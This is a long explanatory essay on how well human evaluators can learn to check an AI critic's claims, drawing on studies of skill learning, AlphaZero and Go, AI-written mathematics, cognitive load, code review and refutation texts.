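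Evaluators can also reuse what they learn. Someone who reviews medical studies all year will meet the problem of selected patients repeatedly, so an hour spent learning about it may save more time than it took within weeks. Fifty-eight hours of teaching is far too much for one claim but reasonable for a reviewer who will apply it to hundreds.

Other considerations suggest the table's estimates are too low. Koedinger's learners began at 65% correct, and most were taking courses for which they had the prerequisites. An evaluator facing a deep flaw may start much lower. If the evaluator begins at 20% correct and improves at the same rate of 0.09 per opportunity, the formula gives about 31 opportunities instead of eight, which would take more than two hours instead of 35 minutes.

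The table also treats the components as separate, but evaluators can't practise some of them until they have learned others. Suppose an attempt at a fourth component is useful only when the evaluator applies the first three correctly. If they get each of those right 80% of the time, and mistakes are independent, only 51% of attempts will be useful, so they will need about 14 attempts to get seven useful ones.

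For the same reason, 80% may be too low a standard. An evaluator who has mastered five components to that level will apply all five correctly only 33% of the time. To get all five right 80% of the time, they would need to be about 96% reliable on each one. By the formula, that would take about 27 opportunities per component, or two and a quarter hours for all five. This may be too pessimistic, since an evaluator judging a single claim can go back and check a doubtful step. But people also forget, so if the teaching stretches over several days, they will need to practice some of the early components again.

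Finally, someone has to write the practice exercises. The software in Koedinger's datasets gave immediate feedback on tasks that researchers had designed for particular components and, in many cases, refined over several rounds of testing. Earlier experiments had shown that students learned more after researchers corrected how a course was divided into components. Nobody has done this work for a flaw that a critic has only just reported. The critic would have to guess which components the evaluator lacks and write the exercises itself. If it guessed wrong, the evaluator could spend the 35 minutes practising things they already knew.

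## Can a machine teach experts something no human knew?

Tutors and practice software teach what somebody already understands. An AI critic might find a flaw using an idea that no human has had, and then no expert could write the exercises or check the explanation. Chess and Go are good for testing whether people can learn such ideas, because programs play both games better than any human and researchers can score every move.

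### From AlphaZero's network to chess puzzles

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from the program and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

When AlphaZero considers a position, its neural network turns the position into a long list of numbers, called activations. It also searches through possible continuations and ends up with one preferred line of play and many inferior ones. Schut and colleagues reasoned that if an idea lies behind the preferred line, some pattern in the activations should be stronger along that line than along the others. They described each pattern by a list of weights, *v*, and required at every step *t* that:

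*v* · *z*(preferred line, *t*) > *v* · *z*(inferior line, *t*)

Here *z* is the list of activations, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The method also favours lists in which most weights are zero, so that each pattern stands for one idea. For an idea that a plan avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

Ideas that AlphaZero learned late in its training seemed the most likely to be unfamiliar to people, so the researchers searched positions where two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. In one example, AlphaZero moves its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board, although most players would press the attack against Black's exposed king. AlphaZero's plan is slow, but it is the only way to keep the advantage.

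Many of the concepts were familiar or applied to just one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter kept only concepts that another AI system could learn, which removed 97.6% of them. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and was tested on the rest. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

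The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept's weights, first from patterns in human games and then from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and kept only the concepts that the AlphaZero patterns reproduced better. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 would pass both.

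The second filter doesn't prove that no human knew the idea, since a player may understand an idea but rarely get the chance to play it. The researchers also accept that their concepts are related to known ones, such as sacrifices and long-term weaknesses. The new part seems to be how AlphaZero combines these ideas and the positions in which it uses them.

### The grandmasters' results

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside the lines of play AlphaZero had calculated. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and AlphaZero's lines came with no explanation in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

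| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0% to 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33% to 58% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25% to 42% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38% to 47% |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 25% to 47% |

The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gave the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44% (7 out of 16). The journal version counts only 15 puzzles, which raises the score to 47%, but its table still shows the old gain of 6 points.

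One grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on a concept to solving two of four. In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, so that Black would push a pawn to drive it away, and then moved it to the same square. The pawn move weakens the protection around Black's king. In the line AlphaZero calculated, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out better. That trade is normally bad, and White would be lost without the pawn move.

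In another puzzle on the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The grandmaster missed this too, but could give ordinary chess reasons for it after seeing the solution. The queen stops a knight from advancing, protects a pawn and supports the later sacrifice. The player called the sacrifice "not natural". Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common for AlphaZero. The grandmaster may have learned something that neither the player nor the researchers could fully put into words.

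Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. A low score doesn't always mean the player missed the idea. The preprint describes overthinking, in which a grandmaster mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another.

### Learning a concept or learning to expect surprises

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in an average) of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. If eight concepts improved, three didn't change and two got worse, and the total gain was 11 puzzles, it must be at least 0.32. A standard error of 0.32 would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles per concept. So the gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

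The researchers assigned puzzles at random to the first or last round, so neither round was deliberately made harder. But with only four puzzles per concept in each round, one set could easily have been harder by chance.

A bigger problem is the lack of a control group. The grandmasters may have learned from the solutions only that the natural move was usually wrong. Suppose AlphaZero chooses the natural move in 25% of puzzles and each of two strange-looking alternatives in 37.5%. A player who always picks the natural move will score 25%, while one who has learned to avoid it and picks between the other two at random will score 37.5% on average. That difference would account for more than half of the overall gain without anyone having learned a concept.

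Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that players at this level already look for moves that aren't obvious, so they should be hard to influence in this way. That is plausible, but the study could have tested it. The AI students did have a comparison group trained on unrelated positions. Since each grandmaster studied a different set of concepts, the researchers could have tested each player on a few puzzles from someone else's set. If scores had risen just as much on those, the players would have learned AlphaZero's general style rather than the particular concepts.

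The scoring rule matters even more for an evaluator. Agreeing with AlphaZero is a reasonable sign of good chess because AlphaZero plays much better than people do. But someone who has only learned to predict what a system will do can't check whether the system is right. The study used only AlphaZero's preferred lines as solutions, with no deliberately bad ones, so it can't show whether the grandmasters would have rejected a mistaken idea presented the same way.

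The choice of pupils also limits how widely the result applies. These players rank in the top 0.004% worldwide, and Schut and colleagues chose them because they suspected that only experts at the edge of human knowledge could learn the concepts. The grandmasters already knew what a weakened king or a sacrifice was, so they only had to learn a new way of using them. An evaluator who lacks the individual ideas would have much more to learn.

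Even so, the experiment is a counterexample to the view that people can't learn from a system that represents the world in unfamiliar ways. Christiano, Cotra and Xu worried that nobody might be able to translate a system's concepts into human ones. The grandmasters didn't need a translation, because they and AlphaZero shared a board, a set of rules and the goal of winning. Any idea that mattered had to show up as moves, which the players could follow to see where they led. It is much less clear what evaluators could follow in the same way to check a flaw in an economic policy.

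### Go players after AlphaGo

Records of professional Go provide evidence from far more people. In March 2016, AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has had a rating above 3,900, while the later AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the standard formula for such ratings, a human at 3,900 could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it.

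People nevertheless learned from the programs. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used another program, KataGo, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's own choice. The quality of play had hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply.

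Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before the programs arrived, the first new move in a game was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, but afterwards it was only 0.09 points worse. If players had merely been trying strange moves because AlphaGo did, these moves would probably have stayed bad.

The professionals might have memorised the programs' moves without understanding them. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways. The improvement was similar among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Moves also improved after an opponent had departed from the program's recommended play, when a memorised sequence would no longer help. And they improved between the 21st and 50th moves, by which point almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before.

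These tests make pure memorisation unlikely. They resemble a transfer test, in which people apply what they have learned to new cases, and in this respect are better evidence than the grandmasters' puzzles. A player could also get credit for a good move that the program wouldn't have chosen. But KataGo's ratings still determined which moves counted as good, and a comparison of play before and after 2016 can't rule out every other cause.

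An earlier analysis, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), suggests that the kind of help mattered. It studied 1.3 million moves by South Korean Go professionals. After AlphaGo's victory, players could see its moves but had to guess the reasons for them, and their play barely improved. In October 2017 a free program called Leela Zero became available, which showed candidate moves, an estimated chance of winning for each, and a predicted continuation. The professionals then improved markedly in roughly their first 50 moves of each game, but not in their later moves.

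Players doing South Korea's compulsory military service, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly over the same period, while players with access did. The soldiers probably also had less time to practise, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would be.

Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players learned from seeing the AI's reasoning and not from its moves alone. The evidence fits that conclusion, but players could also give Leela Zero any position and get an immediate answer, as often as they liked, whereas only a limited number of AlphaGo's games were available. Unlimited practice with feedback might have produced much of the gain. The improvement also took far longer than an evaluator has if they must judge a critic's claim this week. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarises *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve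 Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) as finding a gain of just over half a percentage point in the first year, which levelled off at two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more.

Chess suggests that we shouldn't expect such gains everywhere. Bilalić and colleagues examined 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players and found that play had improved steadily over four decades, but that newer programs based on neural networks had so far had no significant effect. One likely reason is that older chess programs were already stronger than people by the early 2000s, so the best players had been learning from machines for years. The world's top player, Magnus Carlsen, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player". His style may well have changed, but that doesn't mean his moves became measurably better.

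### Proofs that experts struggle to read

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model, that claimed results on 372 groups of related mathematical problems. Many mathematicians found the manuscripts very hard to read, although a proof should be easier to learn from than a chess program's moves because it is supposed to give the reasons for every step.

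Mathematician Melissa Lee writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. The quality varied, though, and Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

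Finding out what was worth reading also took effort. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one came with a computer-checked proof. He expected the community to need time to accept the results.

Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised 14 more to repair proofs, correct claims, and clarify assumptions and dependencies. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI attributed the discovery to an internal audit.

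A sign error is probably easier to confirm than most flaws once someone points to the line, because a reader can redo the calculation without understanding the whole paper. It takes more knowledge to see that the error can't be repaired and that two other papers fail as a result. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Some of those may be much harder to explain than a wrong sign.

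An earlier result gives the best measure of how long understanding takes. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model needed about 88 hours to develop it and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Two months later, mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

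They had good reason to keep trying, because the proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. But a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Either way, someone who studies the paper to understand the verified proof is studying a different argument.

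Despite these difficulties, humans may still be able to understand the mathematics. Schut and colleagues threw out nearly every concept that another AI system couldn't learn, and taught the rest through the kind of puzzles chess players use every day. OpenAI describes its manuscripts as raw research data. It plans workshops to help mathematicians understand the results, and says future releases should explain more. The first readers had only days or weeks with the manuscripts, while Go professionals had years with their programs.

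Until somebody does that work, a critic's report on one of these papers may be impossible to confirm. Lee asked ChatGPT about the results, and it called at least one of the most prominent "a serious hallucination". To confirm that, someone would have to find the failing step in a paper that may be as hard to read as the one her colleague wanted to throw away.

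## How much of a long technical critique can be absorbed in one session?

Even a flaw that experts understand well can take several pages to explain. An evaluator who reads those pages in an afternoon may know every word and still lose track of the argument, because each step depends on earlier steps that are hard to keep in mind.

People hold such steps in working memory. In 1956 George Miller suggested that its limit was about seven items, and Nelson Cowan later put it at about four chunks, meaning groups that a person treats as one item. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but only four chunks. It also reports that the limit varies with the material, from close to six concrete words to only one or two shaded cubes. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* says that Cowan's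 figure applies when people get little help from grouping or long-term memory.

Familiar combinations take up less room in memory. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments in which people who could not silently rehearse a list recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair. Those who knew the pairs therefore remembered twice as many words.

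These limits come from tests using lists of words and shapes, so they are only a rough guide to arguments. They restrict how many unfamiliar ideas an evaluator can combine at one step, but not how long a critique can be, because the evaluator can reread it.

### Counting the elements

The psychologist John Sweller developed cognitive load theory, which applies these limits to teaching. *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* (Chen, Paas and Sweller, 2023) defines an element as a concept or procedure that someone has to learn. Elements interact if a learner must hold them in mind together to understand them. The symbols of the periodic table are hard to learn because there are so many, but they don't interact, since a learner can memorize the symbol for sodium without knowing the one for chlorine.

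In algebra, by contrast, Chen and colleagues count 28 interacting elements for a novice learning to solve *a*/*b* = *c* for *a*, including the symbols and the reason for each operation. An expert who remembers the whole procedure deals with only one.

The explanation of the hospital flaw contains about eight ideas for a novice:

1. The hospital admits only people who have A or B.
2. A patient without B must therefore have A.
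3. The rate of A among patients without B is therefore 100%, whatever B does to the body.
4. A patient with B gets in with or without A.
5. The rate of A among patients with B is therefore the same as in the town.
6. That rate is 10%.
7. The gap between 10% and 100% comes from the admission rule.
8. The gap is therefore no evidence that B protects against A.

A statistician who knows Berkson's bias needs only two ideas, the familiar pattern and the fact that this hospital's admission rule fits it. Someone else might divide the explanation differently and count six or twelve ideas for a novice, but the statistician would still need far fewer.

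Most people can probably follow the explanation even though it has more than four ideas, because they don't need all eight at once. A reader who has understood the third idea can forget the first two and keep only the result. By the seventh, the reader needs only the two rates and the admission rule. A long critique can work the same way if each step gives the reader a result to use in later steps. It becomes much harder to follow when a late step depends on six earlier results that the reader has only just learned.

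Expertise reduces the number of elements an evaluator must keep in mind only in the areas it covers. In the study of gout and rheumatoid arthritis, the statistician already knows the statistical pattern but still has to learn three things: the researchers required joint aspiration, rheumatologists perform it more often, and the requirement therefore favours the clinic's patients. Together with the pattern, that makes four elements. A rheumatologist already knows the medical facts but may not know the pattern.

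### Reducing the load

Some of the load comes from the material and some from how the writer presents it. Worked examples reduce the load from presentation. Chen and colleagues report that novices learn more from studying solved problems than from solving equivalent ones. A novice solving a problem has to keep track of the goal, the current position and the possible moves, some of which lead nowhere. With a worked example, the novice can study one step at a time.

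This seems to conflict with the evidence that people learn more when they try a problem before reading the answer. The number of interacting elements may explain the difference. An evaluator can predict two rates from an admission rule because the task has few parts. A novice asked to predict the failing step in a long proof would mostly search aimlessly, so a critic would do better to show a small solved case first.

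Layout matters for the same reason. In four experiments on learning to use computer programs, Sweller and Paul Chandler (1994) tested two common faults, making learners match text to a separate source and repeating information they didn't need. Correcting these faults had large effects on learning when the material had many interacting elements, and none when it had few. In a geometry example, Chen and colleagues estimate that writing the steps onto the diagram cuts the load from eight elements to two. A critic can similarly quote the disputed line beside the objection instead of making the evaluator look it up.

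When material has too many interacting elements, Chen and colleagues suggest having the learner first memorise the elements separately, almost by rote, and then learn how they fit together. For the joint-aspiration study, the critic would first teach what the procedure is and who performs it, and only then discuss the sample. But an evaluator who stops after the first stage has only memorised what the critic said, without confirming any of it.

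Checklists can also reduce the load on memory. Horizons reports that a University of Zurich study by Pavlína Wurzel Gonçalves found that checklists can make the search for errors in code more efficient. But the research questions GPT-4 wrote for Recchia's freelancers were also a kind of checklist, and they didn't help.

None of these remedies was designed for critiques. The closest match in education is the erroneous example, a worked solution that contains a mistake. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (2025) pooled 42 papers that compared such examples with correct ones or with ordinary problem solving. The average effect was only 0.136, enough to move an average learner past about five more people in a group of 100. The effect was larger when learners received an explanation of the error or a prompt to explain it themselves. Pointing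 out a mistake therefore teaches little by itself. This is a reason to prefer critiques that explain the error, though the gain from them may still be small.

### One critique for many evaluators

Help that novices need can hinder experts, a pattern called the expertise reversal effect. Novices benefit from seeing every step of a worked example, but experts who already know the procedure still have to read the steps and match them to what they know. Chen and colleagues report that the advantage of worked examples shrinks as learners gain knowledge and can become a disadvantage.

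A meta-analysis of the effect by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod covers 60 studies and almost 6,000 people. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes the meta-analysis and draws the lesson for teachers that no single approach suits every student.

A single critique for a statistician, a rheumatologist and a hospital manager will therefore suit at most one of them. The critic could give everyone the claim and the disputed passage, and let each person open further explanation when they need it. Student teachers in Renkl's study used an optional explanation button sensibly, since those who pressed it were mostly those who knew little. Alternatively, the critic could ask each person a few questions first and then choose the explanation for them.

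But adapting explanations may not help quickly enough. Sibley and Fabian found that students who received technology-based adaptive teaching outperformed others on a delayed test but not on an immediate one, and an evaluator usually has to decide immediately. Adaptation also makes agreement harder to interpret, because if three evaluators accept a claim after reading three different explanations, someone has to check that all three were sound.

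### Can anyone measure the load?

Critics of cognitive load theory say it is hard to test. Beckmann argues that researchers have no valid way to separately measure the load from the material, the load from its presentation and the effort that goes into learning. Without an independent measurement of load, a supporter of the theory can say the load was too high whenever an explanation fails and low enough whenever it succeeds, which doesn't explain much.

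Chen and colleagues answer that researchers can count elements before the experiment, using the material and a test of what the learners know. They admit the counts are estimates and most examples come from well-structured subjects such as mathematics. But they argue that precision matters little when comparing 28 elements with one.

The theory can reasonably predict large differences, such as the hospital critique being harder for a novice than for a statistician. It is a poor guide to small ones. A critic can't use it to determine whether an explanation with nine elements is better than one with eleven, so developers would have to test both on real evaluators.

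### Size and pace in code review

Code review offers evidence from people who read technical material for flaws as part of their job. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs and found that review pace affected how many defects developers caught, even after allowing for ability. At 200 lines an hour or slower, developers caught more than half of code defects and nearly two-thirds of design defects. They were reviewing their own programs, so an evaluator reading unfamiliar work may need to go even slower.

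Industry advice is similar. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* calls 200 lines a good limit for one review and 400 the maximum. A blog post by Conley reports that when reviewers went faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. But reviewers may also go faster when the code has few defects, which would produce the same pattern even if speed did no harm. The post also advises stopping after an hour.

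In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 people review one small and two larger code changes. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* reports that they performed significantly better on small changes. Working memory seems to matter most for defects that a reviewer can find only by comparing separate parts of the code. Many deep flaws also require such comparison, because a claim on one page is wrong only in light of an assumption on another.

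Reviewers also pay less attention to what comes last. Fregnan, Braz and Çalikli (2022), in *First Come First Served*, moved a defective file from first to last place. This cut the odds of finding one type of defect by 64%, so a reviewer with a 50% chance of finding it in the first file would have about a 26% chance in the last. The move didn't affect the odds of finding the other type.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for the same pattern in 330,343 real code changes. With each additional file in a change, the odds that a given file received any comment fell by about 8.7%. If that rate holds, ten extra files cut the odds by about 60%. But the consequences looked modest. Later bug fixes touched 56.7% of the files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth, and files with more comments did not need fewer fixes.

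Changes of around ten files had the lowest rate of later fixes, and both smaller and larger changes had higher rates. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may not give reviewers enough context. The data are observational, so other differences between the projects could explain the pattern, but a critic that splits an argument into very small pieces could also leave evaluators without enough context.

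A reviewer may neglect the last file because of fatigue or because time has run out. Other evidence is just as ambiguous. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. Developers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss the defect, which could mean that they were overworked or that they received harder code.

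### More code for the same reviewers

AI has increased how much reviewers have to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, about 90% of code changes carried the company's label for AI-written work.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
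|---|---|---|
| Volume of changes | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with written human comments | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Each reviewer's load doubled, but the typical reviewer still commented on only about three changes a month. The extra reviews were mostly approvals without a comment. We would expect this if people can examine only so much code closely, though some of those approvals may have followed careful reading.

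He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, so quality did not collapse. But this measure misses many defects, and the results come from one company that was unusually keen on AI. Still, they show that an evaluator who spends an hour on a long critique of one deep flaw has an hour less for a queue that is already growing.

### Long comments from AI reviewers

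Developers act on long AI comments slightly less often than on short ones. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 53,000 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex on Python projects. The median length was 356 characters for comments that developers acted on and 405 for the rest. The gap was wider for comments about faulty behaviour, with medians of 480 and 634. Developers were still slightly less likely to act on longer comments after the researchers accounted for other features of the comments.

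Developers were about as likely to act on a comment with several kinds of explanation, such as a rule, an example or a benefit, as on a comment with only one. They acted on 69% of comments with one kind, 72% of those with two and 65% of those with four or more. They acted on 76% of comments that included suggested code, compared with 65% of the others.

*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) had found a similar pattern with older models. Developers addressed 23% of valid AI comments that were mostly code and 4% of those with no code. Comment length again had only a weak effect.

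None of this shows that long explanations overload people. Complicated flaws take longer to describe and to fix, and developers often rejected comments because the comments were wrong. Developers can also act on a comment without understanding it, by pasting in the suggested code. The comments were also short for technical critiques, typically about as long as the explanation of the hospital flaw, so these studies provide little evidence about ten-page critiques.

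### What several sessions can fix

At 200 lines an hour, a review of 1,000 lines takes five hours. Spreading it over five days should reduce fatigue, and the evaluator can start each session with a different file so that no file always comes last. The evaluator can also use separate sessions to learn the parts before the whole. Someone who learns about joint aspiration on Monday and practises spotting selected samples on Tuesday may have only two or three things to combine on Wednesday.

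Even if evaluators study a critique over several sessions, they still have to combine its parts in one sitting. If the last step of an argument depends on six results, the evaluator needs to hold all six in mind at once, and a week of reading won't help unless some of them have become familiar enough to remember as a single unit. Splitting the work can even hide a flaw if the evaluator reads an assumption on Monday and the claim that contradicts it on Thursday. It also doesn't reduce the total learning time or give an overloaded reviewer more hours.

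The evaluator also needs a way to resume the argument after each break. The critic could summarize what the evaluator has established so far, but an evaluator who relies on that summary is deferring to the critic about their own earlier work. It would be safer for evaluators to write the summary themselves at the end of each session and note in it any steps they accepted without following.

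## Can a critique overturn a belief the evaluator holds with confidence?

An evaluator can follow every step of a critique and still think the work is right, because learning a new idea is different from giving up an old one. Suppose two people evaluate the hospital study. One has never thought about how researchers choose their samples. The other is sure the comparison is fair because both groups of patients come from the same hospital. Both need to learn how the admission rule creates the gap between 10% and 100%, but the second evaluator also has to give up a reason that sounds sensible and has probably been right in other cases. The second evaluator may understand the explanation and still treat it as a minor caveat.

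### What it takes to replace a belief

Conceptual change is learning that replaces or reorganises an existing belief. *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception* (Posner, Strike and colleagues, 1982) gives four conditions for it. People must be dissatisfied with their current idea and find the new one intelligible, plausible and fruitful. A fruitful idea explains or predicts things beyond the case at hand.

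For example, many people believe that the Earth's shadow causes the phases of the moon. A teacher can make them doubt this by pointing out that a half moon is often visible in the afternoon, while the Sun is still up. The Earth isn't between the Sun and the moon then, so it can't be casting a shadow on the moon. The correct idea is that sunlight always falls on half of the moon, and we see more or less of that half as the moon moves. *The assimilation and accommodation of concepts in astronomy* describes lessons on the moon's phases that followed the four conditions, including a chance for students to use the new idea to explain and predict observations.

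None of the conditions requires the new idea to be true, so a false critique can also make an evaluator dissatisfied with a correct belief and offer a clear, plausible replacement that seems to explain a lot.

Michelene Chi, who studied the physics student's tutoring, argues that some misconceptions resist correction because people have put something in the wrong basic category. A student who thinks the heart puts oxygen into the blood has one false belief, which a sentence may correct. But students who think of electric current as a substance that a bulb uses up, when it is actually a process, will interpret each new fact about current as a fact about a substance. On Chi's account, they need to learn about the right category before corrections can help.

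Andrea diSessa, another researcher in physics education, doubts that beginners have such orderly beliefs. He thinks they have many loose fragments of knowledge from everyday experience and use whichever one a situation brings to mind. One such fragment, "closer means stronger," is right about the heat of a fire, but it also leads people to say that summer is warm because the Earth is nearer the Sun. The fragment isn't false, so a teacher only needs to show where it doesn't apply.

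The two accounts suggest different critiques. If the evaluator's knowledge consists of loose fragments, one of them may already be the right idea for judging the hospital study. A critic could ask whether a survey at the door of a gym would show how much a town exercises. An evaluator who objects to the survey already knows that how people enter a sample matters, and only needs help applying this to the hospital. An evaluator who sees nothing wrong with the survey may think a statistical association is a fact about people's bodies, regardless of who is in the sample, and evidence about one more hospital is unlikely to change that. Each account could be right about some evaluators, so it makes sense for the critic to ask before explaining.

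### Stating the mistake

A refutation text states a misconception, says that it is wrong and explains why. A critic could write one for the evaluator who trusts the hospital comparison:

> The comparison is unfair because the two groups, though patients of the same hospital, were admitted for different reasons. The hospital admitted patients without B only because they have A, but it would have admitted patients with B whether or not they had A.

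In *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, Schroeder and Kucera (2022) combined 44 comparisons with 3,869 participants and found that refutation text improved learning by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, which would move an average learner past about 16 more people in a group of 100. This is about two and a half times the effect Wittwer and Renkl found for adding explanations to worked examples, though the comparison is rough because the learners and control conditions differed.

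A later meta-analysis by Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (2025), also found that refutation texts had a consistent advantage over texts without a refutation. None of the other factors they examined made the advantage larger or smaller. Refutations may work about equally well for many readers and topics, or the experiments may have varied too little to reveal a difference.

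Muller, Bewes and colleagues (2008), in *Saying the wrong thing*, tested the same idea with videos. They randomly assigned 364 first-year physics students to one of four presentations on Newton's first and second laws of motion. The first was a concise lecture. The second added extra interesting information to that lecture, and the third instead added common misconceptions and refuted them. The fourth covered the same material as a conversation between a tutor and a student who held the misconceptions.

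Students learned most from the two videos that included misconceptions, with effect sizes of about 0.8 compared with the concise lecture. The extended lecture did not produce such gains, so extra material alone can't explain the difference. A clear lecture probably leaves many misconceptions in place because students who think they know the subject hear what they expect to hear. In the earlier experiment, too, an explanation taught more when it came with a warning about what students tend to believe.

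A refutation also gives people more to keep in mind, which seems to conflict with advice to reduce cognitive load. Muller, Sharma and Reimann (2008), in *Raising cognitive load with linear multimedia to promote conceptual change*, distinguish load that wastes effort from load that contributes to learning, and look for ways to increase the second kind. Comparing a wrong idea with the right one is useful if the learner holds the wrong idea, but an evaluator who has never thought that patients of the same hospital must be comparable would only have an extra paragraph to read.

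### When confidence helps

When people learn the right answer to a general-knowledge question they got wrong, they are more likely to remember it later if they had been sure of their wrong answer. Psychologists call this the hypercorrection effect.

Surprise may explain why people are more likely to correct mistakes they made with confidence. *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect* (Fazio, 2010) reports that people also remembered the source of the feedback better after a confident mistake, and after a correct answer they had been unsure about. Both outcomes are unexpected, so people may pay more attention to the feedback. Prior knowledge could also contribute. People tend to be confident about subjects they know well, and new facts about a familiar subject are easier to remember.

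The corrections often last at least a week. In Fazio's last experiment, the confident mistakes that people had corrected after feedback were still corrected a week later. *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* (2011) also reports the effect after a week, but some of the old answers came back. When people forgot the correction, they were more likely to repeat their original mistake if they had been sure of it. Andrew Butler, one of the researchers, suggested having students practise recalling the right answer so that they don't fall back on the old one (Duke Today, 2012).

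Most of this research used trivia questions, as *Hypercorrection of high-confidence errors in the classroom* (2018) points out. Someone who learns that hospital samples can mislead may have to reconsider studies they have trusted for years, whereas correcting a mistake about the capital of Australia changes only one fact.

These findings are consistent if confidence is not the main obstacle. In the quiz, people learn explicitly that they were wrong and get a simple replacement. A refutation text does the same for a more complicated belief, while an ordinary explanation may leave the learner unaware of any conflict. How hard a belief is to replace probably depends on how many other beliefs rely on it and whether the person can see that the new idea contradicts it.

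An evaluator also differs from someone taking a quiz, who can assume that the answer key is right. The critic may be wrong, and the evaluator's job is to find out. How far a report should change their mind depends on how much more likely it is when the work is flawed than when it is sound:

odds of a flaw after the report = odds before × (chance of this report if the work is flawed / chance of it if the work is sound)

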